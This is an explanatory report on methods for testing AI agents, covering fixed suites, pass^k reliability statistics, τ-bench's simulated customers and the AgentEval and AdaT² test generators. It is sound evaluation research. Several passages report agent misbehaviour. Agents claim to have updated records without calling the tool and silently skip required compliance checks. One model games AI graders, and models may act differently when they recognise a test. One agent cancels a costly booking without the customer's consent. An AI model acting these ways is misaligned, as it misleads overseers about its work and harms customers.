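# Alternatives to fixed test suites for AI agents: generated tests, property-based testing and runtime monitoring

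## What fixed test suites miss, and how an alternative can be judged

An AI agent consists of a language model and the prompts, tools and other software that let it act over several steps. To book a flight or repair a program, for example, it reads the results of its own actions and picks the next one. Developers commonly test agents with a fixed test suite, which is a set of tasks and pass criteria written in advance and reused unchanged. Researchers and companies have also built methods that generate new tests, check general rules instead of listed examples, replay real usage, or monitor the agent while it works.

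### An agent, its trace and its oracle

For example, an airline's customer service agent might be able to look up a booking, cancel it and issue a refund, each through a tool, which is a function that the model can call. The airline's rule is that before the agent cancels anything, it must tell the customer what it will cancel and on what terms, and the customer must agree. In a good run, a customer writes that she can no longer travel on Friday. The agent looks up her booking, tells her that she will get back $180 of her $240 fare, and waits. After she agrees, the agent calls the cancellation tool and tells her that the booking is cancelled. In a bad run, the agent receives the same first message, looks up the booking and cancels it at once, but its closing message may be word for word the same.

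The trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. The oracle, a term from software testing, is whatever decides whether the run was correct. It can be a query to the booking database, a reference solution, a rule applied to the trace, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's trace. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent writes from what it has done. The agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

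Even the database is not enough to check the confirmation rule, because both runs leave it in the same state, with one booking cancelled and one refund issued. Only the trace shows whether the customer agreed before the cancellation call. Agreement can be hard to judge from the trace, because customers write things like "fine, as long as there's no fee". If there is a $60 fee, the customer has not agreed, but a rule that searches for "fine" or "yes" would pass the run. A judge model would probably catch this, though perhaps not every time.

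### Where a fixed suite falls short

Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. For the airline, these would cover the mistakes its staff have already seen or can imagine. They might not cover a customer with two bookings who agrees to cancel one and loses the other, or one who agrees, then changes her mind while the cancellation tool is slow to respond. If the suite omits these cases, a perfect score doesn't show whether the agent handles them correctly.

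Tasks also become less useful over time, for two reasons that call for different remedies. The tasks or their solutions can leak into the text that developers train new models on, and the score then partly measures memory. Tasks can also become too easy without any leak, because agents have improved and all of them pass. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSTEER*, name overfitting, contamination and saturated scores as the weaknesses of static benchmarks, the public suites that developers use to compare models. One of these is SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports from software projects. Anthropic notes that models' scores on it rose from 40% to above 80% in a year.

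ARC-AGI-3 lost its value as a test faster than that. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning benchmarks, announced it on 25 March 2026. It consists of turn-based puzzle games in which the agent sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number first-time human players needed, and 100% means that the agent finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as they did. At launch, every frontier model (the most capable models of the day) scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC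 Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), published on 18 November. That score was on the adapted setup. On the standard one, the model scored 70.3%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The gap between the two setups comes entirely from the software around the model. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, using features the model's developer built for this purpose. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of these two features on an earlier model.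 A suite score therefore measures the model and its software together, and whether a suite is "used up" depends on the setup. On the standard setup, the games still separated the leading models in early December, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

Leaked games probably don't explain the rise. ARC Prize took its September scores on unpublished games to guard against overfitting and contamination, as its technical report on the previous year's contest, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), explains. The agents became good at this kind of game, and later ones needed little hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard for an open-source model running offline on a single graphics card. ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027, but an airline with fifty home-made tasks has to write its own replacements.

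A fresh task still gives unreliable results if its oracle, the check that decides whether the agent passed, is weak. The airline's database check is too weak because it passes the agent that never asked. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports similar failures in 470 adversarial trials, each 50 turns long, across finance, healthcare and code generation. Agents built on frontier models claimed to have logged or updated a record when they had never called the tool, and they silently skipped compliance checks that their instructions required, yet their final answers looked helpful. Bousetouane is affiliated with the maker of the testing tool used in the study, and adversarial trials are a poor guide to how often such failures happen with ordinary customers. It is harder to dispute that they happen, because anyone with the trace can see that the call is missing. Coding benchmarks also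 have weak checks, which TestJack addresses by writing new tests for each solution a coding agent submits.

An oracle can also be too strict. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considered this a better solution for the customer, though the airline might object to the loophole. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a run, and this task seems not to meet it. According to Shi and colleagues, most tests that grade an agent's route as well as its result compare the route with a single reference path, so they penalise other legitimate routes. A judge model is more flexible, but an agent may learn to produce what the judge scores highly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets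 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), found it "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", though this was his impression from using the model rather than a measurement.

Fixed suites also contain many cues that a model is being tested, such as a customer named Jane Doe, a database with only four bookings, or wording that may have been online for a year before the model's training began. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves. An agent could ask for confirmation every time in a test but skip the question when a real customer is in a hurry. Recognition alone does not invalidate a result, because the model may behave as it would have anyway. Testers have to compare its behaviour with and without the cues to see whether they make a difference. As part of its Deployment Simulation, which replays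 real conversations with an unreleased model, OpenAI has measured how often models recognise that they are being tested.

### What one run hides

Language models produce varying output, so an agent may pass a task in the morning and fail it in the afternoon. A single run per task hides this. Suppose that the airline's agent handles a certain cancellation correctly in 90% of independent runs. The chance that it does so eight times in a row is

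0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43,

or 43%. This quantity has a name, pass^k: the probability that all of k independent runs of a task succeed. Here pass^1 is 90% and pass^8 is 43%. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and it moves the other way, to more than 99.99% for the same agent at k = 8. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, as when a programmer can pick the best of several attempts, and pass^k for agents whose users expect the same reliability every time. Nobody wants a cancellation handled correctly on one attempt out of eight.

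To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task n times, counts the c successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains successes only:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With nine successes in ten runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, which gives a pass^2 of 80%. The tester has to do this for each task and average afterwards. Consider two agents that both average 90% over ten tasks. One succeeds nine times in ten on every task, and its pass^8 is 43%. The other always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent has one defect that a developer can look for; the first is unreliable everywhere.

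Rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose the agent goes through 200 independent cancellations and asks for confirmation in every one. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of 200 clean runs is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015.

If the agent failed in more than about 1.5% of runs, the 200 runs would have exposed at least one failure with a probability above 95%. At that confidence level, 200 runs without a failure are compatible with any lower rate. For an airline with 10,000 cancellations a day, a 1.5% failure rate would mean 150 customers a day losing a booking without having agreed to it. This upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

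Both calculations assume independent runs, and the second also assumes that the runs resemble the agent's real work. Running one scripted conversation two hundred times gives an upper bound on the failure rate for that conversation only. More repetitions of the same script would not bound the rate among customers who write in half-sentences or have two bookings.

### What fixed suites do well

Developers still have good reasons to keep their fixed suites. Bousetouane, whose own method is meant to go beyond static benchmarks, grants that they are standardised, repeatable and easy to compare across models. If the airline changes its prompt on Monday and the score on the same fifty tasks drops on Tuesday by more than the usual variation between runs, the prompt is probably the cause. If Tuesday's tasks were new, they might just have been harder. The same holds for comparisons between two models,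 or between this year's agent and last year's. Anthropic points out that a static set of tasks also gives a team a baseline for response time, cost per task and error rate without extra work.

A suite that has become too easy to rank agents can still serve as a regression suite, which a team runs after each change to check that the agent can still do what it could before. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a fall means that something has broken. Rerunning it takes little human effort because nobody has to write anything new, but the computing cost varies. Shi and colleagues put one pass through a benchmark with long tasks at hundreds of dollars, and ARC Prize's best standard-setup run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000.

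### Comparing the alternatives

We can classify any method of testing an agent by where the inputs come from, what the oracle is, and when the check runs. For the airline's fifty tasks, the inputs come from the staff, the oracle is a database query, and the check runs before release.

Changing the source of the inputs changes which failures can turn up. A program can combine bookings, fares and customer requests in ways that nobody would write by hand, and a language model can invent a customer who argues. Logs of real conversations are realistic, but Bousetouane warns that they may underrepresent rare and serious risks, and they contain only what has already happened. None of these sources helps if the oracle stays the same. With the old database check, an agent that cancels without asking would still pass ten thousand generated cancellation tests.

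Timing determines what a tester can do about a failure. A check before release can stop the release. Once the agent is in use, a runtime monitor, software that checks the agent's actions as they happen, can block the cancellation call before the booking is lost. A check on the finished trace comes too late for that, but it can trigger an apology and a rebooking. Checks during a run can also save money. Shi and colleagues' DynSTEER system scores a run stage by stage and halts it when recovery looks impossible, which saved 17.74% of the agent's steps on one benchmark and 8.40% on another. However, it may halt a run that would have recovered.

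The most direct measure of how well a method works is the number of real faults it finds. Since nobody knows how many faults an agent has, researchers sometimes insert some and count how many of these seeded faults the method detects. This gives an exact detection rate, but only for the kinds of faults they thought to insert.

When violations are rare, even a low rate of false alarms (reported failures in acceptable runs) can make most alarms wrong. Suppose 15 of 1,000 cancellations break the confirmation rule, and a check catches 95% of the violations but also flags 5% of the good runs. It will raise about 14 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so more than three quarters of the alarms will be wrong. The staff who have to read them may soon stop doing so.

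Coverage is the share of relevant situations that the tests reach. Testers can count lines of code in ordinary software, but an agent has no equivalent total, so they count the tools it called, the policy rules that applied or the different orders of tool calls. Coverage figures are rarely comparable unless they count the same thing. Cost includes model calls, the work of writing rules or generators, and the time people spend sorting alarms.

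The measure closest to what the airline wants to know is how accurately tests predict the agent's behaviour after release. For example, if the agent skips the confirmation in 2% of test runs, the airline wants to know whether it also skips it with 2% of customers. Measuring this requires someone to record the prediction before release and count the failures afterwards. Outside researchers can rarely do this, because the companies that run the agents hold the traces of real conversations.

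## τ-bench: simulated users and how closely they match real people

τ-bench is a set of customer service tasks in which a language model, called a simulated user, plays the customer. In 2026, two groups paid people to play the customer instead and compared the results with those from the simulated user. This method doesn't require access to real customers' conversations.

### How a task runs

Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) uses as its example an airline task in which the simulated user receives a written instruction. She wants to change the destination of her latest booking from Los Angeles to San Francisco, keeping the same day, and if that is impossible, she wants to cancel and rebook. The agent never sees this instruction. It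 has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the booking database. Under the policy, the cheapest tickets cannot be changed and can be cancelled only within 24 hours of booking.

The simulated user opens the conversation. The agent looks up the booking, finds a cheap ticket bought the day before, explains the rule and offers to cancel. Before each reply, the simulated user reads its instruction and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls. When it treats the matter as finished, it writes a stop marker. A program then compares the final database with the one outcome the task's writers expected. If the customer asked for information, such as a refund amount, the program also searches the agent's messages for it. The agent passes only if every check succeeds.

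τ-bench is still a fixed test suite, because every run of a task uses the same starting database, policy, instruction and expected outcome. Only the conversation varies, since both models can word their messages differently each time. The check works only if every acceptable conversation leads to the same database, so Yao and colleagues ran each draft instruction, read the trace and removed ambiguities, such as an unstated payment method, until they saw only one possible result. Varying the conversation was enough to expose unreliable agents. GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Like the airline's database query, the check can pass an agent that never asked the customer first, as τ-bench's designers acknowledge.

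### What the successors changed

In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telephone company whose customers must also act on their phones, for example by switching off airplane mode. The simulated user operates a mock phone through 30 tools, and the agent has to talk the user through the repair. GPT-4.1's success rate on these tasks was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a customer than when it controlled the phone itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower.

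A program also writes the telephone tasks. It builds them from blocks, each containing a fault, the steps that repair it and a test that the repair worked. The program combines these blocks into 2,285 tasks, and checks that the listed steps solve each task and that the task remains unsolved until every step is done. The benchmark uses 114 of these tasks. Some include a short description of the customer, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming.

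Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement describes the 2026 version, which adds a bank with 698 internal documents that the agent must search, and spoken calls with background noise and a simulated customer who interrupts. It also fixes faulty tasks from earlier versions. Later that year, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build entire customer service agents for *τ^τ-Bench*, and scored those customer service agents on conversations with simulated users.

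### People in the simulated user's place

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the shop tasks. There were roughly 340 participants, in eight groups of about 40 and one of 22, and each person did four tasks. GPT-4o was the agent in every run and also played the simulated user. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50.0% of the time with the simulated user.

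This small average difference combines larger ones in opposite directions. The researchers had picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with the simulated user. With people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never solved, and only 39.0% of the time on those it had solved in three of the five runs. Chance probably explains part of the first gap. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time still has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so a selection of never-solved tasks will include some that it failed through bad luck. Chance explains the second gap less well, because the success rate on tasks picked at 60% should move towards the agent's average across all the shop's tasks, which was 68%, when they are rerun. However, three tasks per level is a very small sample.

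The agent's success rate also depends on who plays the customer. With White speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as with the simulated user. With Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time, and with those aged 55 and over, 33.4%. The score also changes with the model that simulates the user. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

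Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the user across all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They also tested 31 models as the simulated user, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%, but worse with four models that developers had trained specially to imitate users or human speech. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to those four models' trouble following complex instructions. One of these models sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

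In both studies, simulated users were wordier or more polite than people. The table compares GPT-4o with the human participants.

| Share of the customer's messages that... | People | GPT-4o | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| contain polite phrases | 19.9% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| contain a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| contain polite phrases | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
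| are at most three words long | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
| propose a change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. A human participant, asked for identification, typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, needed three. It answered in full sentences and agreed to the return in a single message that named the item, the order number and the refund method. An agent tested only with simulated customers like this never has to decide whether a reply such as "fine, as long as there's no fee" counts as agreement.

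Simulated users that behaved less like the participants did not always produce a larger gap in the agent's success rate. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gaps across the groups. The average gap was 9.6 points between GPT-4o and the participants, compared with 8.1 points between different batches of participants. GPT-5.1 behaved more like the participants than GPT-4o did, on average across the study's four behavioural scores, but its gap was 17.2 points.

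The people in both studies were following a script, and a participant who misreads or forgets part of it can make a task fail. Real customers can be vague, but they have no script to misread. When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. Success rates with paid participants may therefore be lower than an agent would achieve with real customers, which would make simulated users look more lenient than they are. Zhou and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using a judge model to discard conversations in which the participant had played the role badly. In a trial on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 good ones and accepted 2 of the 11 bad ones.

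### Errors that the score assigns to the agent

A failed database check does not show whether the agent or the simulated user caused the failure. If the simulated user asks the agent to cancel the wrong booking and the agent correctly does so, the database differs from the expected one and the agent fails.

Estimates of how often the simulated user causes a failure vary widely. Yao and colleagues read failed airline runs and blamed the simulated user for 2% to 4% of them. Barres and colleagues had two annotators check every message from the simulated user, this time played by GPT-4.1, against its instructions. They found errors in 47 of 100 airline conversations and 20 of 50 shop conversations. The errors made the task impossible in 13 of the airline conversations and 6 of the shop ones. As the agent, GPT-4.1 failed about 44% of airline runs and 26% of shop runs. If the annotated conversations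 were typical, the simulated user caused around 30% of the airline failures and nearly half of the shop failures. The shop estimate is based on only six conversations, but it is close to the 40% that Seshadri and colleagues found.

These later estimates deserve more weight, partly because the annotators in *τ²-Bench* checked whole conversations message by message. The simulated user's share of failures should also grow as agents improve, because a better agent makes fewer mistakes but still cannot complete a task that the simulated user has made impossible. With fatal simulated-user errors in 13% of conversations, even a perfect agent would score only 87%.

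Simulated-user errors that help the agent are harder to notice than those that hurt it, because testers have less reason to read the trace of a successful run. A simulated user may volunteer a detail that the agent should have asked for, or give in when the agent struggles. In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to look for successful runs in which the simulated user had broken its instructions. Across five existing methods of building simulated users, such runs made up 48% to 61% of successes. Not every breach helped the agent, so these figures are upper limits on the share of successes that a lenient simulated user could explain.

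### Faults in the tasks

Some of τ-bench's expected outcomes are wrong or too easy to reach. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. In many of these, the right response is to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found contradictory booking policies, and customers told to pay "with the credit card" when they had several on file. Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, uses only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, according to its *Benchmark* page. The other 24 have faults such as wrong answer keys or flights on dates already past.

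Sierra drew on outside audits to repair tasks in τ³-bench. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, then had two judge models rate the repaired airline tasks. The judges' average scores for how well the expected outcome fitted the task description were only 3.5 and 4.5 out of 10. These low scores are weak evidence of remaining faults, because τ³-bench often gives only the final result as the expected outcome, and the judges were looking for a fuller description.

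Both comparisons with people used tasks from before these repairs, so their success rates are unreliable. The differences between people and simulated users are less affected, because both groups faced the same tasks and answer keys. A task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, pulls the measured difference towards zero. Ambiguous instructions are a bigger problem, because a person and a model may interpret them differently, and only one may choose the expected card. Zhou and colleagues' comparison is more exposed to these faults, because the 24 faulty airline tasks make up about 15% of their set, while Seshadri and colleagues used only shop tasks.

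### Making simulated users more faithful

A simulated user can be faithful to its instructions or to the way people behave, and most attempts to improve simulated users have tried to make them follow their instructions more closely. Yao and colleagues had a second model check each of the simulated user's messages before the agent saw it, but this had little effect on the share of failures that the user caused. Giving the simulated user tools may work better. In the telephone tasks, where a mock phone determines what the user can see and do, Barres and colleagues found user errors in 8 of 50 conversations, 3 of them fatal. But the telephone tasks also differ from the airline and shop tasks in other ways, and they did not try the method on those.

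ARGUS keeps the simulated customer's goals in a list, which one model draws up from the instruction. Before each message to the agent, another model updates the list and then writes the message. It can add new needs, remove those the agent has met, change existing ones, or leave the list alone. In the shop tasks, this reduced the rate at which simulated users broke a constraint in their instructions to 21.7%, compared with 39.3% to 46.6% for other methods. The share of successes that involved a breach fell to 33.6%. A judge model produced these figures. Zheng and colleagues report that its scores agreed well with experts' judgments, but they did not compare the conversations with those of real customers. With the largest model as the customer, ARGUS raised the agent's success rate from 50.4% to 64.4% in the shop tasks but lowered it from 47.2% to 42.4% in the airline tasks.

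Prompting simulated users to behave more like people has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the average gap in agent success between simulated and real users widened from 18 to 29 points.

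Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use polite phrases sparingly. The simulated results moved 4.9 points closer to those of African American Vernacular English speakers and 2.4 points further from those of Standard American English speakers. Eleven of the 18 tasks also changed difficulty level, which the researchers take as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt. But with five runs per task, many of these changes could be due to chance. If the five runs were repeated with the same prompt, a task that the agent solves half the time would change level about three times out of four.

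*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same task with several different simulated users. It has 806 tasks in six fields, including health advice and travel planning, and separately checks whether each simulated user keeps to its assigned character. Among the 20 models tested, those that did well on the tasks did not always meet the needs that individual users expressed.

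Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. Neither of the two studies with human participants could check this, because all the participants in each study talked to the same agent.

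## AgentEval: mapping an agent's workflow through conversation and testing its checks

τ-bench's designers could read the airline's policy and database, so they knew which checks the agent had to make and wrote tasks around them. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, present AgentEval, a program that generates tests without access to either. It can only send the agent messages, read the replies and start a new conversation. From the replies it builds a map of how the agent handles requests, and it uses the map to write tests that try to get past the agent's checks.

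In AgentEval, a workflow boundary is a point where the agent must check something before continuing, such as the customer's identity or her agreement to a cancellation. These points are hard to test because a single message rarely reaches them. The airline's agent asks for confirmation only after it has found the booking and checked that the policy allows a cancellation, so the tester must first bring the conversation to that point.

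### Building the map

AgentEval starts with 12 exploratory conversations of up to six turns each. In the first, a language model playing the customer asks what the agent can do. In the next two, it carries an ordinary request through to the end, and in the fourth it repeats an earlier request to check whether the agent responds the same way. For each later conversation, a planning model reads the traces so far and picks something they do not cover well. The traces contain only messages because AgentEval has no access to tool calls.

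In one conversation with the airline agent from τ³-bench, the customer gives her user ID and asks to cancel a booking. The agent lists three bookings and asks which one she wants to cancel and why. She names Z7GOZK and says her plans have changed. The agent says this booking is eligible and asks whether to go ahead. She says yes, and the agent reports the cancellation. In another conversation, the customer picks an ineligible booking, and the agent refuses and explains the policy.

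A language model then reads all the traces and labels each turn with what the customer did and what the agent did. It gives the same label to different wordings of the same step, such as "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?". It labels the question about Z7GOZK "request confirmation", the agent's last message "confirm completion", and the refusal in the other conversation "deny and explain policy".

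A simple counting procedure builds the workflow graph from these labels. Each distinct agent activity becomes a node. When one activity directly follows another in a trace, the procedure draws an arrow from the first to the second, records what the customer did in between and counts how often this happened. The method comes from process mining, which reconstructs business processes from event logs. In the airline's graph, an arrow marked with the customer's "yes" leads from "request confirmation" to "confirm completion", and this was the only way the agent reached the second activity. One complete graph of this agent had 46 activities and 54 arrows.

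### Testing a check

AgentEval goes through the nodes a few at a time and prompts a language model to write tests that disturb the conversation near each one. At the confirmation step, for example, the customer could say yes before the agent has asked, or insist on cancelling a booking that the agent has just refused to cancel. Each test lists the customer's messages, the criteria for passing and failing, and a turn limit. If the disturbance needs earlier turns, the messages first replay the route that led to the node during exploration, and then one message departs from it.

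To run the test, AgentEval resets the agent, and a language model sends the messages one by one, adapting them to the replies. A separate judge model then reads the conversation and marks the test as pass, fail or inconclusive. In the test with the early yes, the agent should still ask before it cancels Z7GOZK. It fails if it reports the cancellation straight away. The verdict is inconclusive if the conversation never reaches the check.

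A similar test exposed a real fault. The customer asked to cancel a business-class round trip for two, gave a reason, and then withdrew the request in her next message. By then the agent had cancelled the $8,872 booking without telling her what it was about to do or asking her to confirm.

AgentEval also generates functional tests, which replay a successful workflow without disturbing it and check that the agent still completes it and states the same values. One of these tests caught the shop's agent giving the price difference between a $94.01 kettle and a $102.02 one as $7.01 instead of $8.01. A team can rerun both kinds of test after every change to its agent, so AgentEval's output is itself a fixed test suite, generated automatically for one agent.

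### How good the tests were

Lin and colleagues ran AgentEval five times on each of four τ³-bench agents, one each for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank. They did not use the benchmark's own tasks. Another language model, acting as auditor, scored the results with access to everything hidden from AgentEval, including the agents' source code, databases and tool calls.

The auditor accepted 87% to 97% of the functional tests as valid, depending on the agent. These tests covered 72% of the bank agent's documented behaviours and 87% to 95% of the other agents'. Of the 50 boundary tests per agent, 89% to 98% were valid, and they covered 38.8 to 46.0 distinct boundaries on average. The judge raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of the correct boundary runs and 1% to 6% of the correct functional ones. Exploring an agent, writing one kind of test and running those tests took less than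 two hours on average.

The auditor's labels are less reliable than these figures suggest. The auditor classified 81 failed boundary runs as real faults, but when the researchers compared each one with the policy and the tool calls, they confirmed only 43. For the functional tests, they confirmed 43 of 69. The published rates imply about 35 more boundary runs that the auditor labelled false alarms, which brings the total to roughly 115 reported boundary failures. A little over a third of these were confirmed faults. If the 38 boundary failures the researchers did not confirm were all false alarms, the true false-alarm rate would be about twice the reported one. The workload is still manageable, because a suite of 50 boundary tests produces about six failure reports, two of which are real faults.

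To find out what the graph contributes, the researchers compared AgentEval with three simpler ways of writing boundary tests. The table gives the average number of distinct boundaries for each agent and the average number of runs with a confirmed fault, summed across the four agents.

| What the test-writing model receives | Airline | Shop | Telephone | Bank | Runs with a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
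| Traces only | 36.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 6.4 |
| Traces and a random turn to disturb | 31.2 | 31.6 | 28.0 | 36.2 | 7.8 |
| Traces and a summary of the graph | 41.0 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 37.4 | 4.2 |
| Traces, summary and a node to target (AgentEval) | 46.0 | 42.6 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 8.6 |

A summary of the graph helped only with the airline's agent. Giving the model one node at a time as a target helped with all four agents, though for the telephone company's agent the gain over traces alone was much smaller than the variation between repetitions. Disturbing a random turn covered the fewest boundaries but produced almost as many runs with a confirmed fault (last column) as AgentEval did. The numbers are small, and some of those runs may have hit the same fault, since 21% to 43% of the random-turn tests were duplicates. Even so, the count of distinct boundaries seems to be a poor predictor of how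 many faults a suite will find.

The planned opening conversations made little difference. Without them, coverage of documented behaviours fell by about three percentage points for three agents and rose by three for the shop's agent.

### Seeded faults

Because the agents had few real faults, Lin and colleagues also planted some. They first edited single replies in recorded conversations so that the agent stated a wrong value or skipped a check. The judge detected 74.3 of these 89 faults on average (83%). They then altered the agents themselves and reran the related tests. The tests caught 28.0 of 32 agents with a changed policy rule in the prompt (88%) and 17.0 of 29 agents with a tool that returned or stored wrong data (59%).

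The detection rate for faulty tools was lowest in the shop, at 43%. The shop's agent often worked out the correct value from context. These cases hardly count as missed failures, because the customer received the right information. At other times the agent noticed the tool's result was wrong and transferred the customer to a human, and the judge's verdict was inconclusive.

These rates are probably higher than a team would see in practice. The researchers planted each fault in behaviour that an existing, hand-checked test already covered, and they made sure the fault could show up in the conversation. The experiment therefore measures how well AgentEval recognises a fault once a test reaches it, but gives little evidence of how often AgentEval would have written the necessary test.

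### What the conversation does not show

If the airline's agent tells a customer that she will get $180 back but its refund tool pays out $140, AgentEval passes the run because nothing in the conversation is wrong. It also misses an extra tool call that the agent never mentions. A database query would catch the wrong refund but miss a cancellation without consent, so a team that owns the agent has good reason to check both the conversation and the database. Testers who can see tool calls can also use them to guide the search for failures, as VeriGrey does with planted instructions.

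AgentEval also derives some of its expected results from the agent it is testing. If the agent quotes a wrong fee during exploration, a functional test will treat that fee as correct. If the agent never asks for confirmation, the graph has no confirmation step to target. The test-writing model might still test for one, but only from its general knowledge of how such agents should behave.

### What AdaT² improved

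The graph marks where a check might be but not what the agent should do there, so the model that writes the tests has to supply the expected behaviour. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a successor that largely the same team published in October, found that the model often gets this wrong. Between 22% and 36% of AgentEval's tests were reasonable but checked for behaviour that the agent's prompt, tools and documents did not define. Most of these tested general conversational habits, such as asking for a missing value.

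AdaT² replaces the graph with rules extracted from the agent's replies, since agents often state a rule when they refuse a request. One such rule is that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. In a plain test of this rule, the customer asks to move one of two business-class flights to economy, and the agent should say that this is not allowed. AdaT² then varies the tests with 91 prepared instructions, such as leaving out a required detail or approving only part of a proposed change. With 126 rules, there are 11,466 pairs of rule and instruction, and one run may try at most 400 of them.

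To choose a pair, AdaT² takes the rule least similar to those it has already varied, and then the instruction k with the highest score

f(k) = q(θₖ) · q(μₖ) · 0.5^mₖ.

Here θₖ is the probability that the instruction can be applied to a rule, and μₖ is the average reward of the resulting tests, where a pass counts as 1, an inconclusive verdict as 0.5 and a fail as 0. The function q gives an optimistic estimate of each, so that AdaT² may still choose instructions with little evidence against them. The last factor halves the score for each time AdaT² has already tried the instruction.

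AdaT² rewards tests that the agent passes, even though it is meant to find faults. The researchers explain that a failure may come from a defective test or a mistaken judge, and that tests with a pass verdict were valid more often. Choosing pairs this way mainly saves effort. AdaT² needed 52 attempts to write 50 varied tests for the airline, compared with about 75 when it chose pairs at random, but validity was almost the same.

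With the same exploratory conversations and test-writing model, 63% to 83% of AdaT²'s tests were valid and based entirely on written rules, compared with 48% to 68% of AgentEval's. Lin and colleagues also rewrote eight passages in the airline's policy and eight in the shop's. AdaT²'s tests detected all eight changes at the airline and four at the shop, while AgentEval's detected five and two. Tests that a model wrote directly from the traces, without a graph or extracted rules, detected six at the airline and one at the shop. However, AdaT²'s suites had more than three times as many tests as AgentEval's, and the researchers used their own reimplementation of AgentEval.

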